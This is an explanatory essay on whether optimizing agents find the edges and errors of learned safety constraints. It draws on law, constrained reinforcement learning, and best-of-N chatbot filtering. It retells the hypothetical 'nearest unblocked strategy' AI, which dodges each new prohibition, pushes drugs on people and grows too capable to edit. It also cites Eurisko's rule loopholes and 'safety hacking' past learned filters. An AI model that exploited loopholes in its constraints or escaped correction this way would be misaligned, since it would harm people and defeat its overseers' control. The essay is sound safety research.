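# Do optimizing agents find the edges and errors of learned safety constraints, and what can rule design learn from law?

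## Why a search for the best permitted option ends at the limit

A safety constraint limits what an AI system may do while it pursues some other goal. For example, a warehouse robot should move goods quickly without hitting anyone, and a chatbot should help its users without helping them make weapons. Engineers can write some of these limits by hand, such as a maximum speed, but nobody has a formula for "dangerous answer" or "too close to that person". So developers collect examples, label them safe or unsafe, and train a model to tell the two apart. The result is a learned constraint, a limit on permitted actions that a model estimates from data. Because it is an estimate, it can differ from the limit the designers intended.

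Another process then searches for the most rewarding action that the estimate allows. This process may be a training algorithm, a procedure that samples many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, or an AI agent making a plan. A firm looking for the most profitable product it can legally sell does much the same thing. All of these are optimizers, which search for the option that scores highest on some objective. The worry is that a capable optimizer will systematically end up at the edge of a learned constraint, or in a place where the constraint is wrong. People often confuse these two outcomes, but only the second shows that something has gone wrong.

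The problem is older in law, where taxpayers and manufacturers have designed their conduct around precise limits. Legislators have responded in some cases with vaguer rules that leave more for judges to decide.

### When a limit binds

A hypothetical delivery vehicle chooses only its speed, *v*, in kilometres per hour, and a trip is worth 160*v* − *v*². The value rises with speed at first because parcels arrive sooner, then falls because fast driving burns more fuel and breaks things. It peaks at 80 km/h, where the trip is worth 6,400.

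If the limit is 60, the best permitted speed is exactly 60, because each extra kilometre per hour up to the limit increases the trip's value, which is 5,959 at 59 and 6,000 at 60. The vehicle is simply obeying the limit, which may be perfectly correct. If the limit were 90, the vehicle would drive at 80, just as it would with no limit.

A constraint is binding if the chosen option meets it exactly and slack if the option leaves room to spare. The slope of the value curve at a binding limit is the constraint's shadow price, which is how much the optimizer would gain per unit of extra room. At 60 km/h the slope is 160 − 2 × 60 = 40, so raising the limit by 1 km/h would gain the vehicle about 40. A slack constraint has a shadow price of zero.

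The vehicle in the example drives at the limit of 60 km/h because its value curve has a single peak, at 80. If the curve had a second peak at 40 that was higher than the value at 60, the vehicle would drive at 40, even though the limit had ruled out the better option at 80. The same reasoning holds with many variables, because a search that can still improve its score without crossing the limit has not finished. So a constraint that rules out the optimizer's best option will usually move its choice to the boundary.

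In *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi ex Rel. Knox*, the US Supreme Court addressed whether it is wrong to approach a legal limit on purpose (Holmes, 1930). Superior Oil sold gasoline to shrimp packers at their wharves in Biloxi, Mississippi, and the state taxed gasoline at three to four cents a gallon. The company had the masters of the packers' boats sign papers describing each load as a consignment to Louisiana, hoping the sales would count as interstate commerce, which the state could not tax. Holmes held that the wish to escape the tax was immaterial, because the meaning of a line in the law is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" without passing it.

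Superior Oil lost anyway. The packers had the gasoline before the boats left and could do what they liked with it, and nobody in Louisiana was waiting to receive it. The papers made a taxable sale look like an untaxed one. Holmes conceded that the case was near the line, and two justices dissented. But an inspector who read only the papers would have passed every sale, which is a separate problem from the company's going close to the limit.

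### Exploiting an error

Suppose the vehicle's true safe speed is 60 km/h, but the vehicle takes its limit from a model's estimate. If the model estimates 55, the vehicle drives at 55 and the trip's value is 225 lower than at 60. If the model estimates 65, the vehicle drives at 65, which is unsafe, and the trip's value is 175 higher than at 60. In both cases the optimizer goes to the edge of what the constraint accepts, but only in the second does it exploit an error, because the constraint accepts a speed above the limit the designers intended. An unsafe option that a learned constraint classifies as safe is a false acceptance.

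A vehicle that would travel at 50 km/h even without a limit would be safe under either estimate. Operating at the limit is harmless when the limit is correct, but it leaves no margin for a mistake in the estimate.

Engineers encountered this problem long before anyone trained a safety model. A linear program is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and its best solution can always be found at a corner of the permitted region, where several constraints are at their limits. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 such problems from NETLIB, a standard test collection, and found that slight changes in the data could make the supposedly optimal solution severely violate its constraints. They then computed "robust" solutions, which satisfy the constraints even when the data are somewhat off, and on these problems the robust solutions performed almost as well.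 In the vehicle example, too, a margin of 3 km/h would reduce the trip's value by only about 2%. But a designer has to know roughly how large the errors can be before choosing a margin.

### A hundred options and a noisy estimate

The vehicle used a single estimate. Most optimizers compare many options, each with its own estimate, which changes the calculation considerably.

Suppose there are 100 options, each with a true safety cost of 27, and the limit is 25, so all of them are unsafe. A model estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. (In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a model that predicts future safety cost is called a cost critic.) The model accepts an option only if it underestimates the cost by at least 2, or two standard deviations, which happens about 2.3% of the time.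 Considered one option at a time, the model looks good because it rejects nearly 98% of them.

The chance that it rejects all 100 is 0.977 to the power of 100, or about 10%, so the chance that it accepts at least one is about 90%. The table gives the same calculation for searches of other sizes and for a model whose errors are half as large.

| Unsafe options searched | Chance of at least one false acceptance, error SD 1 | Same, error SD 0.5 |
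|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 21% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 96% |

Halving the error helps a lot at any fixed size of search. The worse model reaches 90% with 100 options, while the better one needs about 73,000. That makes the better model practically safe for a person comparing plans, but a computer can get through 73,000 options quickly.

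The example rests on two assumptions, and both can fail. One is that the errors are independent. If a single shared error shifted all 100 estimates together, the chance of any false acceptance would stay at 2.3% however many options there were, although in those 2.3% of cases the model would accept every option. Real models fall between these two cases, since similar options tend to get similar errors.

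The other assumption is that the search favours the unsafe options. Suppose the 100 unsafe options are mixed with 10,000 safe ones, each so far below the limit that the model accepts practically all of them. If every unsafe option has a higher reward than every safe one, the optimizer picks an unsafe option whenever the model accepts one, which is 90% of the time. If reward is unrelated to safety, the two or so unsafe options that the model accepts compete with 10,000 others, and one of them wins about once in 4,400 searches. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases. The results differ because of how reward is related to danger, especially among the highest-scoring options, and a test of the model's accuracy alone would not reveal that.

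The general effect has several names, including "Goodhart's Curse", which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined. An article of that title on the forum LessWrong starts with auctions. If every bidder's estimate of an item's value is right on average but noisy, the winner probably guessed too high. The article also shows that a search favours options with the least certain estimates. Suppose five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five others lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. One of the losing actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

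According to *Goodhart's Curse*, the effect is weaker when estimates are precise, when their errors move together, or when the best option's lead is larger than the noise. In some simple cases, such as two quantities with an ordinary bell-curve correlation, picking the highest value of the measurable one is still the best way to get a lot of the other. The article adds that nobody has yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the effect.

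*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that a sufficiently accurate model removes the problem. It studies estimated benefits rather than safety costs, but the same mechanism applies. The paper simulates a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, designed so that no assignment can do better than a random one. The standard method fits a predictive model, optimizes the assignment against it, and then uses predictions to evaluate the result. The estimated gain was around 60%, while the true gain was zero.

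The paper shows that the curse can arise despite several safeguards: a model that is accurate on held-out data, stable and well calibrated; randomized historical data; a model family rich enough to contain the truth; and separate samples for optimizing and evaluating. This happens because flexible models shrink their estimates towards zero where data are thin. That bias is small on average over the historical data, but it can become large on the unusual decisions that an optimizer selects. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two relied on this kind of evaluation. This does not prove that the real refugee programs achieve nothing. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind those programs established gains with a method that does not depend on such a model.

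The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) tested a rule that limits the probability of going over budget, and injected controlled errors into the quantities it used. Noise that averaged zero produced no violations at any level up to 30%, because it moved the rule's choice away from the option at the boundary. Systematic underestimation of cost had the largest effect, but violations rose only once the bias made the rule classify a truly unaffordable strategy as affordable. A naive rule did far worse under the same bias, with violation rates between 28.9% and 88.7%. The 90% in the example above therefore describes an optimizer that treats each estimate as correct. One that allows for its own uncertainty can do much better, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

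### The nearest unblocked strategy

So far the errors have come from noise or from bias in a model. A constraint can also fail because its designers did not think of something. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, illustrates this with a story. Programmers build an AI whose goal is human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it works out that heroin makes people happy, so the programmers penalize giving people heroin. The AI turns to cocaine. They penalize a list of drugs, and it starts planning research into a drug that is not on the list. They penalize the forcible use of any psychoactive drug by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more patch, it goes back to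 taking out the garbage and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit and discovers that it could alter brains to make their own opiates.

At each step, the best remaining option is whichever one is most like the forbidden option but not covered by the prohibition. The forbidden option scored highest because it served the goal, and options close to it mostly serve the goal too. The constraint is binding, as before, but its boundary is set by words instead of a number. In the example of the 100 options, the errors fell at random, so the search had to be large enough to hit one. Here the gap in the prohibition is next to the option that scored best, where a search is likely to start.

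Arbital gives three preconditions. First, the system must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search that responds to a blocked option by moving to a similar one that meets the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbouring options. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because if the centre square is banned, a designer can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Third, the system must lack a complete specification of what its designers value. Chess is too rich for anyone to list the good moves, but it fails this third condition. A chess program has an exact definition of checkmate, so its programmers do not have to keep patching the definition of a win.

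An early example is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame in the early 1980s. The rules required each side to hold back a minimum tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to slow the swap, but the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

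In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano mostly accepted the argument, but read it as a reason not to build systems that maximize an explicit goal minus some ad hoc penalties. He expected sensible developers to avoid such designs in any case. The exchange ended with Yudkowsky's reply that the alternatives Christiano favoured, which choose whatever an overseer would approve of, would probably also turn out to maximize something over a rich space once someone specified them in full.

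Another reply is that a system can learn from its patches, which probably removes the silliest loopholes but leaves the arithmetic of the last section in place for the rest. A cleaning robot told not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones might infer that it should not break vases. Present-day models do generalize from examples, often well. But the inference depends on the intended lesson being the simpler one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits the evidence at least as well as the lesson they hoped to teach. A prohibition inferred from examples is also a learned constraint, with its own false acceptances.

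Zack Davis's essay *Just Make a New Rule!* takes a more relaxed view, at least of human society. When the United States banned lead paint in 1978, manufacturers stopped making it. Some kept using mercury until that was banned in 1991, and then they stopped that too. They had used lead carbonate only because it was convenient. Davis argues that long fights over loopholes break out only when people object to what the rule is meant to achieve. Income tax is his example, because the state and the taxpayer both want the money, and taxpayers hide cash sales, move funds offshore and book private spending as business expenses to keep it.

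The shadow price shows why this is a good argument. The lead ban cost a paint company little once it had another pigment, so looseness in the ban was worth little to it. A tax costs the taxpayer the whole amount every year, so a loophole is worth more. One commenter on the essay doubted that rules can settle even ordinary disputes so easily. If a forum bans "moron", the quarrelling users move to "idiot" and then to "numbskull", and a moderator who finally bans calling people children also stops a father from posting a picture of his own children. Davis grants that people could not constrain a superintelligence by listing rules. For AI systems between people and a superintelligence, much depends on whether the harm itself earns the reward or is only one convenient way to earn it.

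### Rules and standards

Lawyers describe the choice between patching a list and leaving matters to judgment as a choice between rules and standards. A rule attaches a fixed result to stated facts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A driver who exceeds 65 has broken the law and a driver at 65 or below has not, regardless of other circumstances. A rule like this, which depends on a precise threshold or test, is called a bright line. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves the decision to judgment.

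The legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or an official decides what it required in the case at hand. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to settle the details in advance. Standards cost more to use, both for the person who has to guess what a judge will think and for the judge. Rules also tend to be over- and underinclusive. The 65 limit catches a careful driver doing 70 on an empty road and misses a reckless one doing 60 in fog. Underinclusion leaves room for an unblocked strategy. Some legal systems use both forms at once. US partnership tax, for example, lays a broad standard over detailed rules.

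*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a command is from when its detail is set. On Kaplow's definition, a trained safety filter is a rule, because training fixes its content before the optimizer begins to search. It is an extremely complicated rule, and it is easy to mistake for judgment because it can draw distinctions too fine for anyone to write down. A person who reads the finished plan and asks whether it was reasonably safe is applying a standard.

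## A robot's learned estimate of danger in constrained reinforcement learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, a simulated robot learns to earn reward while a second model learns which actions are dangerous. The robot's behaviour determines much of the second model's training data. This setting is unusually good for checking claims that agents exploit errors in a learned constraint, because researchers can run one policy a thousand times and compare the estimated danger with the real danger.

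### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step *t* the robot is in some state, such as a set of positions and speeds, and takes an action. It receives a reward *r* and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

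The constrained version adds a cost *c* at every step and a limit *d* on the total. The problem is to find the policy that

maximizes E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over many episodes, and γ is a discount factor, a number just under 1 that gives later steps slightly less weight. For example, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) counts each step a robot spends above a speed threshold as 1 and allows a total of 5 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

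Because the limit applies to the average cost per episode, a policy can exceed it in individual episodes even when the constraint contains no error. A policy with a cost of 0 in 24 out of 25 episodes and 600 in the other one averages 24, which satisfies a limit of 25. A policy whose average is exactly at the limit will exceed it in about half of its episodes, if the costs vary evenly around their average.

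### The policy and its two critics

Most of the algorithms in this field train three neural networks together. The policy network chooses actions. The reward critic predicts how much reward will follow an action, written *Q*, and the cost critic predicts how much cost will follow, written *C*. One common design repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm records each state, action, reward and cost.
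2. The cost critic moves its prediction for each recorded action towards *c* + γ*C*′, where *c* is the cost just paid and *C*′ is the critic's own prediction for the next step. This is a Bellman update. The reward critic does the same with rewards.
3. The policy shifts towards actions with a higher value of *Q* − λ*C*.
4. The algorithm raises the number λ if the total cost is above *d* and lowers it if the total is below.

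The number λ is a running estimate of the limit's shadow price.

Violations can occur in this loop even with a perfect cost critic. Step 4 reacts only after the robot has exceeded its cost limit, so λ can rise too late, overshoot, fall and start again. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes this oscillation and a general instability near the limit in methods that penalize a policy only after it crosses that limit. The paper's method rewards the policy for staying within the limit and gradually turns that reward into a penalty as costs rise.

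Exploration is another cause of safety violations. An "on-policy" algorithm learns only from what the latest policy did, while an "off-policy" one also reuses old data and so needs fewer trials. Off-policy algorithms have the worse safety record, which Li and colleagues attribute to exploration that ignores danger and to estimates of danger that are too low. Only the low estimates are errors in the learned constraint.

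### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Suppose a critic's errors average zero for every action. If the algorithm picks the action with the lowest estimated danger, the estimate for that action will still be too low on average. The lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for the action that is truly least dangerous. Since the estimate for the least dangerous action is right on average, the lowest estimate is on average at most the true minimum.

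If two actions each have a true cost of 1, and the critic's error for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, then each estimate is either 0 or 2. The four possible pairs of estimates, (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2), are equally likely. The lower estimate is 0 in three pairs and 2 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5, while the true minimum is 1.

This is the selection effect from the example of the 100 options, except that a Bellman update reuses the result. Consider a state one step earlier, where the robot incurs no cost and then faces this choice. Ignoring the discount, its true future cost is 1, but the critic learns 0.5. One step before that, the robot chooses between two such states. With fresh errors of +1 or −1, each estimate is −0.5 or 1.5, and the lower of the two averages 0, so the critic predicts no cost two steps before an unavoidable cost of 1.

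Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that an algorithm takes this minimum mainly when the policy is over its limit, because the update then pushes towards actions with the lowest estimated cost. The pressure to be safe therefore produces the bias. A milder form is present whenever λ is above zero, since choosing by *Q* − λ*C* favours actions with overestimated reward and underestimated cost.

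When the critic underestimates cost, a rewarding but dangerous action can pass as safe. Suppose a robot can go around some hazards for a reward of 50 and a true cost of 10, or through them for a reward of 80 and a true cost of 40, and the cost limit is 25. If the critic puts the cost of the shortcut at 20, it falsely accepts the shortcut as safe, and the policy shifts towards it. The Bellman updates carry the low estimate back to earlier states, so routes that lead to the shortcut also start to look safe. Gao and colleagues argue that these accumulating underestimates produce increasingly unsafe policies.

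Further learning partly corrects underestimates of danger. Once the robot drives through the hazards, it observes the true value of 40, and the critic's estimate for the shortcut goes up. A robot that keeps learning will therefore tend to correct its underestimates by committing violations. Its overestimates may last and reduce its reward, because it avoids the actions whose danger it overestimates and never collects the data that would correct the error.

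In offline learning, the algorithm has a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates by trying actions out. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, add that errors in the reward critic and the cost critic do different amounts of damage. The reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, so an error that shifts every reward estimate equally is harmless. The algorithm compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so the cost critic must also get the absolute values right.

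### Measuring the bias

Gao and colleagues examined two standard algorithms to check whether real critics have this bias. Constrained Policy Optimization looks for the best policy within a small region around the current one. PID Lagrangian adjusts λ with the kind of feedback controller that engineers use to hold a temperature steady. At various points in training, the researchers compared the critic's estimates with the true cost, calculated by averaging over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated cost in the environments tested.

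Their correction, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), keeps a memory of states in which the robot recently incurred a cost. When the robot reaches a new state, the algorithm compares it with the ten most similar states in memory and adds an extra cost that grows with the similarity. It also compares its estimates with the costs the robot incurred, and shrinks the extra cost if the critic has begun to overestimate.

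The tests covered four navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments, and four running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each method used six random seeds, and each run lasted ten million steps with a cost limit of 25. In the navigation tasks, simple robots either drive to a goal among hazards or circle a point without crossing a boundary. The best circling path follows the outermost edge of the circle, so a good policy stays near the boundary. In the running tasks, simulated bodies run in a straight line under a speed limit.

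MICE stayed within the limit throughout training on the running tasks. On the navigation tasks, it significantly reduced violations and earned about as much reward as the alternatives, or more. Without the correction, PID Lagrangian exceeded the limit in two running tasks and Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded it in a navigation task with a car. Gao and colleagues plot these comparisons as learning curves without a table of totals, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

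Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to test whether raising the estimate of danger by any means would make a robot more careful, even if its critic had not been biased. Each constant reduced the reward, and adding 5 led to more frequent violations than adding 3, so a higher estimate is not automatically safer. A likely reason is that adding the same constant everywhere leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, and so gives the policy no information about where the hazards are.

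The ablation leaves another explanation open, though. Neural networks tend to forget dangers they have not encountered recently, and Gao and colleagues list protection against this forgetting as a second benefit of the memory. MICE may therefore work partly by removing the bias and partly by keeping the policy from forgetting old hazards.

### Cautious critics and their price

An earlier remedy was to train the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, added a training term that raises the predicted probability of failure for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. If the prediction for a proposed action is above a threshold, the robot draws another. If 100 draws produce nothing acceptable, it takes the action with the lowest prediction.

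Across five simulated tasks, including a four-legged robot learning to walk without falling, this method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The main comparison allowed a failure probability of 0.03 and used four random seeds. Stricter thresholds led to fewer failures, but the robots took longer to learn to earn reward. Even with the threshold at zero, quite a few failures occurred early in training, while the critic was still inaccurate. Such failures are hard to avoid in this design because the critic learns to predict failures from past ones.

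Another approach trains several cost critics and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The usual formula is an upper confidence bound:

cautious estimate = mean of the critics + *k* × their standard deviation,

where a larger *k* means more caution. If four critics predict 20, 22, 24 and 30, the mean is 24 and the standard deviation is about 3.7. With a limit of 25, the mean would pass the action, but with *k* = 1 the cautious estimate is 27.7 and rules it out. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied this bound to a common off-policy algorithm that had severely underestimated cost and often broken its limit. In the example tasks, the new estimate served as an approximate upper bound on the true cost.

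*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four predictions (30 in the example) so that a single low estimate cannot make an action look safe. The paper calls this a heuristic, which seems right, because critics that learn from the same data can all be wrong in the same direction, and then even the highest prediction may be too low. Gao and colleagues found that taking the higher of two critics' predictions reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, because the two networks' errors remained correlated.

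Guo and colleagues' offline learning method, DRCORL, uses an ensemble bound and also keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset. The table compares DRCORL on four running tasks with plain imitation of the data and with two other offline methods. BCQ-Lag weighs reward against cost with a multiplier like λ, and CPQ uses a pessimistic cost critic. The first number in each cell is the reward, scaled so that the best episode in the data is 1. The number in brackets is the cost, scaled so that the limit is 1.

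| Task | Imitation | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (4.36) | 0.99 (8.40) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 (19.04) | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.71 (14.70) | 0.86 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 0.76 (12.14) | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker | 0.78 (5.38) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.74 (0.30) |

DRCORL is the only one of the four methods that stays within the limit on every task, and it usually gives up some reward to do so. CPQ's results show that pessimism can sacrifice too much reward and can also fail to keep the agent within the limit. CPQ was safe on three tasks but earned almost no reward on Walker and negative reward on Ant, and it still far exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah.

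Caution can also stop a robot from finding the safe option. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a low cost but has a small chance of a very high one, while the long route has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent trained to limit its worst-case costs should take the long route. When the chance of the high cost was small enough, an existing cautious algorithm got stuck and took neither route. According to McCarthy and colleagues, the agent overestimated the long route's cost and never corrected the estimate because it did not take that route.

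Their solution is to explore with optimistic estimates of both reward and cost while training the final policy on cautious ones. The agent then found the long route. But Li and colleagues point out that the optimistic phase does not enforce the cost limit while the agent gathers data. They shorten the exploratory steps when the predicted cost approaches the limit, and they discard the lowest predictions of their cost critics. They acknowledge that shortening the steps relies on accurate cost estimates, which are least likely early in training.

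### Unusually high reward as evidence of a violation

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses the attraction of high reward as a source of information, whereas the remedies so far treat it as a hazard. Suppose an expert has found the best possible behaviour within an unwritten limit. If another behaviour from the same starting point would earn more reward, the expert must have avoided it because it breaks the limit.

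The method first learns from the expert's data how the robot's body responds to commands. It then takes 24-step stretches of the expert's behaviour and simulates 64 random variations of each, so the real robot never has to do anything dangerous. It keeps the variations that earn more reward than the expert did, counting the estimated value of the state where each one ends, and trains a constraint model to classify these variations as unsafe.

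The inference is valid if the expert is optimal and the simulation is exact. Zhang and colleagues do not expect either condition to hold perfectly, so they checked the selected trajectories against the true constraint in five simulated tasks. In every task, at least 92% of the trajectories contained a violation. This is less impressive for some tasks, because unsafe states were also common in an ordinary dataset of imperfect behaviour. In the Walker task, 97% of the states in the selected trajectories were unsafe, compared with about 74% in the ordinary dataset. The difference was much larger in the Ant task, where the figures were 85% and about 23%.

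Policies trained with the resulting constraint violated the true limit between 34.6% and 96.8% less often than policies from the main earlier method, which also used data that might contain violations. On Ant, the average fell from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps per 1,000, and reward fell by about a tenth. On HalfCheetah, violations fell only from 83 to 54.3 per 1,000 steps.

On its own, though, the signal doesn't work as a limit. A constraint model trained only on the suspicious trajectories rejected every transition in the test data for all five tasks. It was fairly good at ranking states by danger, but it had no examples showing where danger ends. Zhang and colleagues supply these examples by requiring the expert's own states to count as safe, and by inferring that a limit is probably binding where the expert passes up an easy gain.

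An imperfect expert creates a different problem. If the expert has missed a better safe route, the method will tend to classify that route as a violation. The method is therefore less suited to tasks in which the robot should discover something new than to tasks that people already know how to do nearly as well as the limit allows.

### A statistical bias or a search for errors

The inequality requires only noisy estimates and a procedure that favors low ones, so none of this requires a policy that looks for loopholes. The policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and nothing in the results suggests that they represented the critic or planned around it.

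Training still involves a search, however. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, many algorithms improve the policy by following the slope of the critic's estimates. This moves the policy toward any region where the estimated cost is low and the estimated reward is high, whether the low cost is real or an error, so training does find errors in this weaker sense.

To separate the two effects, one could compare the critic's errors on the actions a policy chooses with its errors on random actions in the same states. A bias that has spread through the Bellman updates should lower both sets of estimates, while selection should make the estimates for the chosen actions worse. Gao and colleagues measured errors only under the current policy, so their results combine the two effects.

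In the table's offline results, plain imitation had costs 4 to 19 times the limit because its data included unsafe behaviour, even though it has no cost critic and does not search for reward. A violation is therefore weak evidence that a method has exploited an error. BCQ-Lag, which searches for reward, had higher costs than imitation on three of the four tasks, and more than three times as high on HalfCheetah. On Walker, the fourth task, its cost was 0.07, compared with 5.38 for imitation. These results are consistent with search sometimes raising costs, but the two methods differ in several other ways, and Guo and colleagues did not measure the critics' errors.

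In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a search for reward without a cost critic mostly selected trajectories that violated a hidden limit. On Ant, the limit applies to forward speed, which the task also rewards, and 87% of the selected trajectories were in violation after one step. On HalfCheetah, the limit applies to position, which changes more slowly. None were in violation after one step, but 83% were by the last. These trajectories crossed a real boundary because doing so increased the reward. If a learned constraint had a false acceptance just beyond that boundary, a search for reward would probably run into it, whatever had caused the error.

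There is good evidence that learned critics underestimate danger, and fairly good evidence that this contributes to violations. For robots of this kind, there is almost no evidence that policies concentrate on a critic's errors more than the selection effect predicts.

Constraints have also held in experiments. DRCORL kept its average cost within limits of 10, 20 and 30, and MICE stayed within its limit on all four running tasks. The accompanying theory is much weaker. For example, Gao and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update of their method can exceed the limit. With the settings from their experiments, the bound allows an excess of about 1,400 times the largest average change in predicted cost that the update causes in any state, minus the extra cost from the memory. If that change were 0.1, the bound would allow an excess of up to 140, while the limit itself is 25.

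Stronger guarantees exist for small problems. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that provably satisfies the constraint in every episode, including the first. The algorithm starts from a policy known to be safe and combines pessimistic estimates of cost with optimistic estimates of reward. The guarantee applies only when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, so it doesn't cover a walking robot.

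The bound on the total reward lost during learning is inversely proportional to the gap between the cost budget and the baseline's expected cost. With a budget of 25, raising the baseline's expected cost from 15 to 24 shrinks the gap from 10 to 1 and makes the bound ten times as large.

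## A safety filter followed by a search for the highest-scoring answer

The robots in the last section learned their policies over millions of steps, which makes it hard to separate a cost critic's bias from the policy's search. A chatbot can search for high-scoring answers under a learned constraint without further training. The operator has the model write several answers to one question, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and sends the user the remaining answer with the highest score from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer.

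Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse this procedure in three steps:

1. The model writes *N* answers independently.
2. A filter gives each answer a safety score between 0 and 1, and the system drops every answer below a threshold.
3. The system returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. If nothing remains, it returns no answer.

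They define safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the learned filter but violates the true safety criterion. Despite the name, the process involves no planning or intent. The model that writes the answers doesn't receive either score.

### Contamination and amplification

An unsafe answer reaches the user only if the filter accepts it and the reward model ranks it first. Wachi and colleagues use "contamination" for the presence of unsafe answers in the accepted pool, and "amplification" for cases where the reward model ranks those answers first more often than their share of the pool would predict.

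Suppose 90% of a model's answers are safe, and the filter accepts 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. About 1.2% of the accepted answers are then unsafe, so a system that returned an accepted answer at random would fail about 1.2% of the time, however many answers it sampled. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for a scorer that outputs only yes or no. The scorer's false positives limit how often the chosen answer is right, even with more samples, while its false negatives only mean that the system needs more samples.

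Ranking the accepted answers removes this ceiling. As *N* grows, the failure rate rises above 1.2% if the unsafe answers tend to get higher reward scores, and falls if they tend to get lower ones.

### How the risk grows with the number of answers

Pick any reward score *t*. Let *s* be the chance that a single sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above *t*, and let *u* be the same chance for an unsafe answer. The system is certain to return an unsafe answer if at least one accepted unsafe answer scores above *t* and no accepted safe answer does. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

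(1 − *s*)ᴺ − (1 − *s* − *u*)ᴺ.

Swapping the roles of safe and unsafe gives an upper bound:

1 − (1 − *u*)ᴺ + (1 − *u* − *s*)ᴺ.

Both hold for every choice of *t*, so one can look for the value that gives the tightest bound.

The simplest case sets *t* at the highest score that any accepted safe answer can get, which makes *s* zero. If 1% of sampled answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score above *t*, the chance of selecting an unsafe answer is at least 1 − 0.99ᴺ. An operator who raises *N* from 100 to 500 in the hope of better answers therefore raises this lower bound from 63% to 99%.

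The scores of safe and unsafe answers usually overlap. With *s* at 0.1% and *u* at 1%, the lower bound is 57% for 100 answers but only 37% for 1,000, because the larger search has probably also found a safe answer that scores above *t*. A larger search therefore needs a higher *t*, and the result depends on whether safe or unsafe answers become scarce first as *t* rises.

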